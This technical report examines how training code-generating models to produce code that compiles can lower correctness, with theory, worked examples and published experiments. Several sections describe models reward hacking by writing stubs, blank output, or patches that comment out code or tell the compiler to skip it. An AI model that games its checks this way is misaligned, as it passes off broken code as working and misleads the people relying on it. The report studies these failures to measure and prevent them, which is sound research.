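# Optimising code generators for compilation: hidden errors in behaviour and how they are measured

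## What a compiler checks and what it leaves unchecked

Code generators are language models that write program text. Programmers use them to write and repair functions, and to translate old programs into newer languages. In languages such as C and Rust, a compiler must then turn that text into something a machine can run, and it rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. Researchers reward models for producing code that compiles, discard outputs that don't, or return the error message to the model for another try. But a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing, so tuning a generator to compile more often doesn't necessarily make its programs more likely to be correct, and may make them less so.

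### From source text to an accepted program

Rust is a good language to start with because its compiler, rustc, is unusually strict. According to the Rust Project's *Overview of the compiler*, rustc first splits the text into tokens (names, numbers, operators, brackets) and assembles them into a tree; a missing brace is an error here. At about the same stage, it links each name to what it refers to. It then works out the type of every expression and checks that the types fit together, so that a function expecting a whole number never receives a piece of text. Next, it runs borrow checking, which enforces Rust's ownership rules and which most other compilers lack. It generates machine code only after these checks.

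Brown University's *What Is Ownership?* illustrates ownership with a short program that stores a string in a variable called `first`, passes it to a function that adds a suffix, and then tries to print `first`. Passing the string moves its ownership into the function, and adding the suffix may free the memory that `first` points to, so reading `first` afterwards could return garbage or crash. The Rust compiler rejects the program with the error "borrow of moved value". Errors of this kind cause many security holes in C, which has no such check, and are a large part of why people want to translate C into Rust.

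Whether code compiles also depends on the compiler's settings. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had three models write patches for 203 vulnerable C and C++ functions, then compiled the same patches under both the compiler's default standard and the 1989 C standard. The 1989 standard accepts functions with no declared return type, which newer standards reject. The share of patches that compiled was 1.9 to 2.7 times as high under the 1989 standard, depending on the model.

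### A translation that compiles and is wrong

None of these checks concerns the purpose of the program. *Writing Automated Tests*, a chapter of the Rust Project's official textbook, illustrates this with a function called `add_two`. The compiler can confirm that `add_two` takes an integer and returns an integer, but it cannot confirm that the function adds two rather than ten. It receives only the program and the rules of the language, and the program's types describe little of its purpose. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* lists other faults that Rust does not class as unsafe, including deadlocks, memory leaks and integer overflow.

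A real case comes from an audit of released C-to-Rust translators by Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*. The C function computes the *n*th hexagonal number. With the names simplified, it reads:

```c
int hexagonal(int n) {
    return n * (2 * n - 1);
}
```

The Rust version replaces the formula with a running sum:

```rust
fn hexagonal(n: i32) -> i32 {
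    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 1..=n {
        total += i * 2 - 1;
    }
    total
}
```

Rewriting a formula as a sum is legitimate. The hexagonal numbers are the running totals of 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, so a loop that added `i * 4 - 3` would have been correct. The loop above adds the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, so it returns *n*² instead of the *n*th hexagonal number.

| *n* | C: *n*(2*n* − 1) | Rust: *n*² |
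|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 190 | 100 |

The compiler accepts this program even though the model got a coefficient wrong, because Rust has no rule about which coefficient is correct. The braces match, every name has a definition, and every value is a 32-bit integer. Integers are copied when a program passes them around, so the program breaks no ownership rules either. If the model had misspelt `total`, compilation would have failed.

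Running the two functions on the same input quickly shows that they differ, provided the input is greater than 1. Their outputs differ by *n*(2*n* − 1) − *n*² = *n*(*n* − 1), which is zero at *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 and positive for every larger *n*. At *n* = 3, for example, the outputs are 15 and 9. A tester who tried only the two smallest inputs would miss the difference.

### Oracles, rates and regressions

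In software testing, an *oracle* is any procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour or form is acceptable. In a translation task, the original program can serve as one, as the C function did above. A compiler is a *weak* oracle, meaning that it checks only a necessary condition for correctness. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with two yes-or-no quantities, *C* for whether the repaired code compiles and *S* for whether it repairs the intended error. If *C* is 0, then *S* must be 0, but if *C* is 1, *S* can be either. The compiler's result has no random error in this model, but it shows only whether the code compiles.

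*Behavioural correctness* means doing what the task or the original program requires on every valid input. Inputs that trigger undefined behaviour in C do not count as valid, because the language defines no correct result for a translation to preserve. A function of one 32-bit integer has over four billion possible inputs, and most programs have far more, so in practice researchers measure correctness on the inputs they test. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026), for example, states that its evaluation counts a translation as successful if it compiles and gives the same outputs as the C program on a supplied set of tests. A translation that passes could still behave differently on other inputs.

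The *compile rate* is the share of generated programs that the compiler accepts. *Conditional correctness* is the share of those accepted programs that are also correct. Since every correct program compiles, the overall share of correct programs is the product of the two:

share correct = compile rate × conditional correctness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline generator attempts 100 tasks. Of its programs, 60 compile and 45 of those are correct, so its conditional correctness is 75%. After the generator is optimised for compilation, 85 programs compile and 40 of those are correct. The compile rate has risen by 25 percentage points, but conditional correctness has fallen to 47% and there are five fewer correct programs. Such a loss, measured against a baseline generator or an earlier version of the same code, is a *semantic regression*.

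If the number of programs that compile in this example rises from 60 to 85 while 45 are still correct, the generator solves as many tasks as before, but the number of programs that compile and are wrong grows from 15 to 40. Failures that used to produce an error message now look like successes to anyone who checks only whether the program compiles. This may matter a great deal to users without good tests, though it hardly matters to those who have them.

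### Why the compiler is such a common target

Running a compiler is automatic and takes little compute, and a compiler already exists for every language in question. It gives a definite result, and when it rejects code it usually reports the line and the reason. Most importantly, it needs no test suite, which is the deciding reason for using it in much of the research on repairing security flaws. As Nepal and colleagues explain, the large collections of vulnerable functions come from public code histories and often have no executable tests for each function. Building a test harness for thousands of them is not currently practical, so researchers use measures that need no tests, and the compile rate is one of the most common.

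Li and colleagues faced the same shortage in an industrial setting. Their training data came from failed builds in a company's internal build system, and they had no executable tests during training. Two correct repairs can look quite different as text, so the obvious substitute, comparing each repair with the one a developer wrote, is also flawed.

Another alternative is a learned judge, such as a reward model trained to score programs. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiers in the Loop* that reward models for code are expensive to train and work poorly outside the languages and libraries they were trained on. The compiler looks attractive compared with these options. It is reliable for the conditions it checks, and a program must compile to be useful.

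### Four ways of optimising for it

The most far-reaching method, reward training (also called reinforcement learning), changes the model itself. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Designers often add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which lowers the score as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty limits how far training can change the model, but it does not depend on whether a given change improves correctness.

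Li and colleagues used a variant called group relative policy optimisation. The model makes eight attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose the score is 1 for code that compiles and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight attempts compile. One is a real repair, and the other is a *stub*, a placeholder such as an empty body or a function that only returns 0. The average is 0.25, and both compiling attempts exceed it by the same amount, so training makes both kinds of output more likely by the same rule.

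Best-of-*N* sampling filters a model's output without changing the model. As Zhou and colleagues set it up, the model makes up to *N* independent attempts and the procedure returns the first one that passes. This can greatly raise the compile rate without making the model any better at programming. If each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of compiling, the chance that at least one of eight compiles is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

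A *repair loop* uses the compiler's error messages as well as its pass-or-fail result. In the version that Nepal and colleagues ran, the model writes a patch and the compiler tries to compile it. If that fails, the model receives the error together with its previous attempt and writes another patch. Patches that compile leave the loop, which runs for three rounds in all. Programmers work in much the same way, but a programmer who deletes a function to silence an error normally knows that the job is not done. The loop accepts any patch that compiles, even one that compiles only because the model deleted a function.

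The checks can also run while the program is still being written. Zhou and colleagues built a system that pauses generation at natural boundaries, such as the end of a statement or function, adds whatever the fragment needs to compile, and runs the compiler. If the fragment passes, the system keeps it and generation continues. If it fails, the system deletes the offending statement and requests a new one, supplying the error message. If the same error persists, the system deletes a larger region, because the cause of an error can precede the line that triggers it. For example, if a translation transfers ownership of a string to one function and needs to print it later, rewriting the print statement won't help, because the earlier call has to pass a copy.

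### Correctness checked after the fact

All four methods can use other oracles, including tests, and some systems do. The evaluation in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* allows up to six attempts per program and retries after either a compile error or a failed test, so the final program depends partly on behaviour.

In the C-to-Rust experiments of Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the Rust compiler guides the model as it writes the translation. The researchers compare the finished translation's behaviour with that of the C afterwards, to check that gains in compilation are not hiding semantic regressions. They don't feed the result back to the model, so a wrong answer doesn't lead it to revise the translation. This makes the comparison fairer evidence about the program than a test the program had to pass before the model could stop revising it. However, the method pushes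 the model only towards code that compiles, and if that makes the code less correct, somebody has to notice the loss in the results and act on it.

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had based policy on whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British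 universities.

Goodhart's law applies fairly directly to compilation. When nobody is selecting for it, compiling may be a reasonable sign that a generator can handle the language, and so perhaps the task. Under selection, programs that compile for other reasons get through too. Nepal and colleagues cite the law to make this point, having found patches in their repair loop that compiled because the model had wrapped the troublesome code in an instruction telling the compiler to skip it. Still, Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law is a reason to be suspicious of a compile check, but it can't be used to predict how much selection pressure would reduce correctness, or whether any would.

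## Theory: when optimising for compilation costs correctness

Simple probability shows that, under idealised forms of filtering and reward training, selecting for programs that compile never makes a generator less likely to write a correct program for a given task. Losses in correctness come from several ways that practical methods depart from these ideals.

Take a single task, such as translating one C function. A generator that samples its output gives some probability to every program it might write. If *C* is the event that the program compiles and *S* the event that it is correct, the earlier formula for the share of correct programs becomes

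*P*(*S*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*S* | *C*)

The last factor is conditional correctness for one task. If the compile rate rises, correctness can fall only if conditional correctness falls by a larger factor. Most of the examples below start from an invented generator. 40% of its programs compile and 20% of all its programs are correct, so its conditional correctness is 50%. If its compile rate doubled to 80%, correctness would fall only if conditional correctness dropped below 25%.

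### Sampling until something compiles

Suppose a procedure draws programs independently until one compiles. It discards failed draws, so they don't affect which compiling program it returns. A compiling program that had probability *p* now has probability *p* / *P*(*C*). This scales the probability of every compiling program by the same factor, so conditional correctness stays the same. Since every output now compiles, the new *P*(*S*) equals the old *P*(*S* | *C*), which cannot be smaller than the old *P*(*S*). This derivation is original but uses only elementary probability.

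With up to *N* attempts, the chance that at least one compiles is 1 − (1 − *P*(*C*))^*N*, which is at least *P*(*C*). Code that compiles is still correct with probability *P*(*S* | *C*). For the example generator, two attempts raise the chance of correct code from 20% to 32% and eight raise it to 49%, but no number of attempts can raise it above *P*(*S* | *C*), which is 50%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe the same ceiling for filters made of unit tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with thorough hidden tests, and used the thinner tests of the original HumanEval benchmark as the filter. Weaker models got wrong programs past the filter more often. For some of them, the ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could match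 GPT-4o. A program has to compile before it can pass any test, so using a compiler as the filter cannot give a higher ceiling than using a test suite that accepts every correct program.

Resampling also increases the share of programs that compile but are wrong, from 20% to 49% after eight attempts in the example. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, deducted up to eight for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing when no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. On a single task, the formula above gives the same expected score per accepted program at every attempt, so the best choice is either to continue indefinitely or never to start. A small best number arises from a mixture of tasks, because the easy ones pass early and later attempts go increasingly to hard tasks, where more of the programs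 that pass are wrong.

The no-loss result also requires the compiler to accept every correct program, which a badly configured compiler may not do. Suppose a missing library made the compiler reject nine in ten of the correct programs but none of the wrong ones it had accepted before. Sampling until something compiled would then lower correctness from 20% to about 9%.

### Rewarding compilation with a KL penalty

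With a KL penalty, reward training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

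new(*x*) = old(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for program *x* and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating this kind of training, includes a short proof. The training objective equals a constant, β log *Z*, minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution above. A divergence is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when the model matches that distribution exactly.

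Applying this to compilation is another step original to this report. If the reward is 1 for a program that compiles and 0 otherwise, training multiplies the probability of every compiling program by exp(1/β)/*Z* and that of every other program by 1/*Z*, where *Z* = *P*(*C*) exp(1/β) + 1 − *P*(*C*). All compiling programs share the same factor, so *P*(*S* | *C*) does not change. That factor is at least 1, so no correct program becomes less probable.

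At β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is about 7.39. For the example generator, *Z* is 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6, or about 3.56. The new compile rate is 0.4 × 7.39 / 3.56, or about 83%. Half of the programs that compile are correct, so about 42% of all generated programs are correct.

| Procedure | Compile | Correct | Conditional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no training | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Up to two attempts | 64% | 32% | 50% |
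| Up to eight attempts | 98% | 49% | 50% |
| Ideal training, β = 1 | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Ideal training, β = 0.5 | 83% | 42% | 50% |
| Ideal training, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal result of training approaches the result of sampling until something compiles.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation, which compares each attempt with others at the same task. With rewards of 0 or 1, each ideal round of training still multiplies the starting model's probabilities by one factor for rewarded outputs and another for the rest. So when the reward is compilation, the share of compiling programs that are correct stays the same in every round. Mroueh also proves that if the share of rewarded outputs settles, it does so above its starting value.

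This method divides rewards by their spread within the group, which strengthens the optimisation pressure at a given β. When 40% of programs compile, a reward gap of 1 becomes a gap of about 2, so at β = 0.5 the first ideal round would lift the compile rate to about 98%, compared with 83% without the division. A β that is cautious under one algorithm may therefore be too weak a constraint under another.

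The proof leaves out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Mroueh checked some of the predictions by training a small model on school mathematics, with correct answers as the reward. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely changed on problems that the model had never solved at the start. The theory predicts this second result, because reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, and a probability of zero stays zero. Likewise, reweighting alone cannot produce a compiling program for a task on which the generator never wrote one.

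### Where real training departs from the ideal

Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best distribution then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. With a compile reward, every program that compiles ties for the highest score, so a generator that writes only stubs gets the same perfect score as one that writes only correct programs.

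Any positive penalty breaks the tie in principle, but a small one breaks it only weakly. By the proof above, a model falls short of the best achievable objective by β times its divergence from the ideal distribution. Suppose stubs make up 1% of the compiling programs at the start and training ends with a generator that writes only stubs. The divergence is about ln 100, or 4.6. At β = 0.01 the shortfall is about 0.05, equivalent to losing five percentage points of compile rate, so an optimiser could settle on this generator and still score close to the maximum. At β = 0.5 the shortfall is about 2.4, more than the whole reward for compiling. Mroueh cites an experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which models exploited automatically checked rewards when the penalty was low.

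Training may find stubs for two reasons, both plausible but unproven. First, a real model has shared parameters, so each update changes its behaviour on many tasks at once, whereas the ideal result treats each program's probability as a separate quantity. A correct solution to one task is usually wrong for the next, but a stub that returns 0 compiles for almost any task that asks for an integer, so the rewards for it accumulate across tasks. Second, short programs contain fewer places for a compile error. Blank output is a related shortcut. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, added a KL penalty after noting that Python's compiler accepts a string of spaces.

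Suppose that training raises the example generator's compile rate to 95%, but four fifths of the compiling programs are stubs and half of the rest are correct. Correctness then falls from 20% to 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9.5%. Half of the real attempts that compile are correct, as before, so the loss comes entirely from stubs replacing real attempts.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, observed how different training methods shift the mix of programs a model writes. They trained a small language model (117 million parameters) on Python functions from GitHub and had it write functions with no prompt. Before further training, 56% of these compiled. The check covers syntax and never runs the function. Their target was the model's original distribution restricted to compiling programs and rescaled, which is the distribution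 you get by filtering out programs that don't compile. Of all distributions over compiling programs, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original. But filtering can only check a complete program, which is awkward for a tool that suggests code as someone types, so they sought to train a model to produce the target distribution directly.

Rewarding compilation alone, with no penalty, quickly raised the compile rate. The functions also became much shorter and simpler, and most had a one-line body, such as one returning a stored value. Two standard measures of diversity improved, but Korbak and colleagues regard this improvement as an artefact of the short programs.

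They also tried rewarding each compiling program in proportion to its probability under the original model. This does not keep the new model close to the old one, although it might seem to, because the average reward is highest when the model always writes the single most probable compiling program. Training eventually reached that point, and the model wrote the same two-line method repeatedly, with a perfect compile rate.

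A third method trained the model to match the target distribution instead of maximising a reward. It raised the compile rate, kept the original model's diversity and shortened the programs only slightly. The experiment could not measure correctness because the functions had no assigned task. It does show that plain reward training can fail to preserve the mix of compiling programs, and the no-loss result depends on preserving it.

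Their later paper distinguishes between choosing the wrong target and approximating the target badly, and both happen with a compile reward. Even the ideal target leaves correctness at the old *P*(*S* | *C*), so it is a poor target for anyone who wants correct programs. But it cannot lower correctness below the baseline, so with a penalty in place, any drop below it has to come from a bad approximation.

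### Repair loops and checks on unfinished code

A repair loop edits a failed program instead of drawing a new one, so the reweighting argument no longer applies. Part of the guarantee still holds if the loop edits only drafts that don't compile. Those drafts are already incorrect, so editing them cannot reduce the number of correct programs, but conditional correctness, the share of compiling programs that are correct, can still fall.

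Suppose the example generator writes 100 drafts, of which 40 compile and 20 are correct. A repair loop then gets 50 of the 60 failed drafts to compile, and 5 of those are correct. The compile rate rises from 40% to 90% and correctness from 20% to 25%, but conditional correctness falls from 50% to 28%. One fresh attempt at each failed draft would have given 64% compiling and 32% correct. Despite its higher compile rate, the repair loop produces fewer correct programs than fresh attempts would, and it leaves 65 programs that compile but are wrong instead of 32.

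Correctness can fall when the loop edits code that already worked. If a model deletes a function to clear an error in one file of a large project, it may break a feature that worked in the previous release. The relevant baseline is then that release, which did compile.

Checks on unfinished code raise a different problem. Suppose a generator opens half its programs with design A and half with design B. Of the A programs, 10% compile and all of those are wrong. Of the B programs, 90% compile and all of those are correct. Overall, 50% of programs compile and 45% are correct. Discarding finished programs that don't compile removes most of the A programs, and 90% of those left are correct. A system that keeps each opening and retries only the remainder gets every program to compile, but half of them still use design A and are wrong. Overall correctness rises from 45% to 50%, while conditional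 correctness, the share of compiling programs that are correct, falls from 90% to 50%.

Checking fragments of code can also prevent a model from writing a correct program, because the program may not compile while it is unfinished. For example, the check may reject a call to a function that the model would have defined ten lines later.

### Averages over many tasks

So far *P*(*S* | *C*) has referred to a single task. Benchmarks pool many tasks, and the pooled figure can fall even when no task gets worse. Take one easy task and one hard one, with equal numbers of attempts at each:

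| | Easy task: compile / correct | Hard task: compile / correct | Pooled: compile / correct | Pooled conditional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 25% | 50% |
| After | 100% / 50% | 50% / 5% | 75% / 27.5% | 37% |

The generator solves more than it did before, and a program that compiles on the easy task is as likely to be correct as it was. Pooled conditional correctness falls because each task is weighted by how often its programs compile, and previously none compiled for the hard task.

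Reweighting alone could not raise the hard task's compilation rate from exactly zero, but a very small starting rate is enough. If 1% of programs for the hard task compiled and 0.1% were correct, allowing 69 attempts would raise these shares to 50% and 5%. The task's own conditional correctness would stay at 10%, yet the pooled figure would fall from about 50% to 37%. A drop in pooled conditional correctness is therefore weak evidence that optimisation has damaged a generator. Testing for damage requires comparing results task by task, or at least comparing the overall share of correct programs.

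### Three meanings of "hidden regression"

A compile rate can hide a regression in three senses, which are easy to confuse:

- *P*(*S*) is lower than the baseline's, as when stubs cut correctness from 20% to 9.5%. The generator produces fewer correct programs.
- *P*(*S* | *C*) is lower than the baseline's, as in the repair loop above. A program that compiles deserves less trust than it used to, though there may be more correct programs in total.
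- The generator fails on tasks that the baseline solved, and gains on other tasks cover the losses. If a baseline solves 45 of 100 tasks and a new method loses 8 of those but solves 10 others, the total rises to 47.

When the compile rate has risen, a lower *P*(*S*) always means a lower *P*(*S* | *C*), but *P*(*S* | *C*) can also fall when *P*(*S*) doesn't. Individual tasks can be lost whether the totals rise, fall or stay the same. Which sense matters depends on the user. A researcher choosing between two generators for new work may care mainly about *P*(*S*). Someone who checks little beyond whether the code compiles is exposed to a fall in *P*(*S* | *C*). A company that replaces its generator and regenerates existing code has reason to worry about the 8 lost tasks, because customers may already depend on them.

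### How compilation fits general results on proxies

A proxy is a measure that someone optimises in place of the real goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can fail. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Filtering by compilation does this because it raises the share of both correct programs and wrong programs that compile. In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the stub example, half of the compiling programs were correct before training and a tenth afterwards.

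Their causal variant includes cases where somebody changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, which they call metric manipulation. Some patches in Nepal and colleagues' repair loop told the compiler to skip the troublesome code, which is similar. The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own aims, but a reward and an optimiser are enough to produce stubs.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. The theorem is of little help for a measure with only two values, such as whether code compiles, but the distinction is useful. Ideal filtering is at worst useless, since it has no further effect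 once every output compiles, whereas collapse into stubs is harmful.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy, here the generator's rule for choosing what to write, raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Compilation is hackable by this definition, because the move from 40% compiling and 20% correct to 95% compiling and 9.5% correct is such a change. The paper's main theorem considers the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. If neither reward rates every policy the same, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

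Almost any practical reward fails that standard, including a finite set of tests, so the theorem isn't specific to compilation. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Safety depends partly on which policies training can reach, and they show that when the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. Penalised training on one task has one ideal result for each value of β, and these results form another restricted set. Compilation is a safe reward on this set because compile rate and correctness rise together along it, but it becomes unsafe once training can leave the set.

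Another definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, corresponds to a lower *P*(*S*). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents it as requiring that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Hacking then occurs if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. Compilation always meets the correlation requirement when some programs are correct and some don't compile. For the example generator, the correlation is 0.61. A good correlation before training therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome from training.

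*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward often rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. Each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction in it. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the optimiser reaches a face of the solid, it has to follow that face, which may lower the true reward. In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Random rewards are a poor model of compilers, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in code generation.

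The same geometry provides a rule for stopping early. Given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, training stops once the proxy improves too slowly for the distance moved. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It works only if the limit is correct, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional, more resource-intensive measurements of the true reward. For a code generator, that would mean running some of its programs during training to see whether they do the task.

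## Experiments that train a model with compilation as the reward

The first researchers to use compile rewards mostly had no tests, which they needed to run programs during training. They measured how often programs compiled and how closely the text resembled human code. Later experiments added tests, or a second model that judges whether the code does its task, so they are better evidence of how a compile reward affects correctness.

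### Early compile rewards

In 2022, Wang and colleagues built CompCoder, which completes unfinished Python functions. They removed the last 25 tokens of each function and trained the model to replace them. The reward was 1 if the completed function compiled and −1 if it did not, less a KL penalty. The check covered syntax only. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model could get the reward with blank output, or by adding very little code when the visible part of a function already compiled. They set a minimum length for completions and counted whitespace-only output as a failure.

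Wang and colleagues raised the compile rate on 5,000 test functions from 46.84% to 94.48%. Reward training alone raised it to 76.48%. The rest of the gain came from a discriminator, a small classifier that learns to predict whether code compiles. They trained it together with the generator, then used it to pick the most promising of five candidate completions. The picking step alone added about 11 points, so part of the total gain comes from filtering.

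Wang and colleagues checked that the code had not degenerated by measuring edit similarity, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the generated text into the original. It was 64.47 before and 64.53 after. A collapse into stubs would probably have lowered it. But small mistakes barely change edit similarity. For example, the faulty line in the hexagonal-number translation differs from a correct one by two characters. They ran no behavioural tests and left them to future work.

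*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder. A program earns the full reward by passing all of a task's unit tests, or by compiling if the task has none. It also earns further credit for resembling a reference solution in structure and data flow, and the reward includes a KL penalty.

The experiment used the same kind of 25-token completion, which had no tests. The compile rate of CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, rose from 52.14% to 97.68%. Exact matches, meaning completions identical to the original text, rose from 42.61% to 42.63%, or about one more in every 5,000 completions.

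All the original functions compiled, so every exact match also compiles, and the two measures can be combined. The share of compiling completions that were exact matches fell from 82% before training to 44% after. About 2,300 more completions compiled, but the number of exact matches barely rose. Some of the additional completions may be correct without matching the original, since exact matching gives only a lower bound on correctness. Shojaee and colleagues argue that the stable scores rule out a shift to simple code that compiles easily, which seems right, but the scores don't show how many of the additional programs work.

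The same paper covers translation between six languages, again with a compile reward because the translated pairs had no unit tests. It measures quality with CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines matching words, structure and data flow. For translations out of Python, the average compile rate rose from 69% to 91%, while CodeBLEU fell from 73.2 to 72.7. CodeBLEU fell most for Python to C, from 56.8 to 52.2, while the compile rate for that pair rose from 71% to 96%. Because the reward included credit for matching structure and data flow, one would expect CodeBLEU to rise. Its fall is weak evidence that the translations got worse, though a correct program can also score lower because it is written differently.

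Shojaee and colleagues also tested the parts of the reward separately, on Java-to-Python translation. Rewarding compilation alone raised the compile rate only slightly, and adding credit for structure raised it further. They suspect that one pass-or-fail result at the end of a whole program gives the model too little to learn from.

### How GRPO ranks attempts

CompCoder and PPOCoder both used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no such network because it compares attempts with each other. It turns each attempt's reward into an *advantage*:

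advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment.

Take the earlier group of eight attempts, in which one is a real repair, one is a stub and six do not compile. Three possible rewards lead to these advantages:

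| Reward | Real repair | Stub | Does not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for compiling, otherwise 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 for correct, 0.5 for compiling only, otherwise 0 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 1 for correct, otherwise 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The middle row is a *layered* reward. It ranks the repair above the stub, but the stub still has a positive advantage, so training makes stubs more probable while most attempts fail to compile. Once the group's average reward passes 0.5, the stub's advantage becomes negative and training makes stubs less probable. If all eight attempts compile and four are real repairs, the repairs get an advantage of +1 and the stubs get −1. With a compile-only reward, all eight would get an advantage of 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

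In a group with no real repair, a layered reward has the same effect as a reward for compilation alone. Suppose two attempts are stubs that compile and six attempts don't compile. The layered reward gives each stub half as much, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving, so each stub gets +1.73 under either reward. Rewarding only correct programs avoids this, but then every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A layered reward therefore provides a signal on tasks that the model cannot yet solve, but it also encourages stubs to some extent.

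### Repairing failed builds

Li and colleagues compared these rewards most directly, in an experiment on failed C and C++ builds. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, worked as an agent that could take up to 50 steps to read and edit files, run commands and call the compiler, and could decide when to stop. A typical project had over 1,300 source files, while a typical repair changed three lines in one file. From 12,618 failed builds, Li and colleagues selected 1,110 tasks for training and 400 for evaluation. Each task came with the developer's own repair, which the researchers cut down to the changes needed to clear the error.

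A second model, Kimi-K2.5, took the place of tests and judged whether each patch that compiled was functionally equivalent to the developer's repair.

One training run rewarded compilation alone. The compile rate rose sharply early on, then fell, and was less steady than in a run with the layered reward. The share of patches that both compiled and were correct according to the judge stagnated or fell slightly on both training and evaluation tasks. Li and colleagues present these results as curves, without exact values. The model also got worse at the basic skill of editing files, with more of its attempts failing.

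They attribute this to the model moving towards shortcuts, such as commenting out the faulty line or inserting a stub, which they say are a poor basis even for compiling reliably. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't show which shortcuts the model used. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.01, and at that weight the generator in the earlier stub example could collapse with almost no penalty.

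The run with the layered reward started from the same base model, which repaired 38.5% of the evaluation tasks before training. Partway through, Li and colleagues split this run into three branches. One continued with the layered reward. Another switched to a reward for correct repairs alone. The third kept the layered reward and added step scores, for which Kimi-K2.5 rated each action within an attempt, so that training could give more weight to the useful ones. At the end of the comparison, the results were:

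| Reward in the branch | Compile | Judged correct | Conditional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 86.3% | 48.0% | 56% |
| Correct repairs only | 84.3% | 47.5% | 56% |
| Layered, with step scores | 89.8% | 53.0% | 59% |

The paper's main reported gain, from 38.5% to 53.5%, came from the full method with step scores. Training with the layered reward alone reached 48.0%, 9.5 points above the base model.

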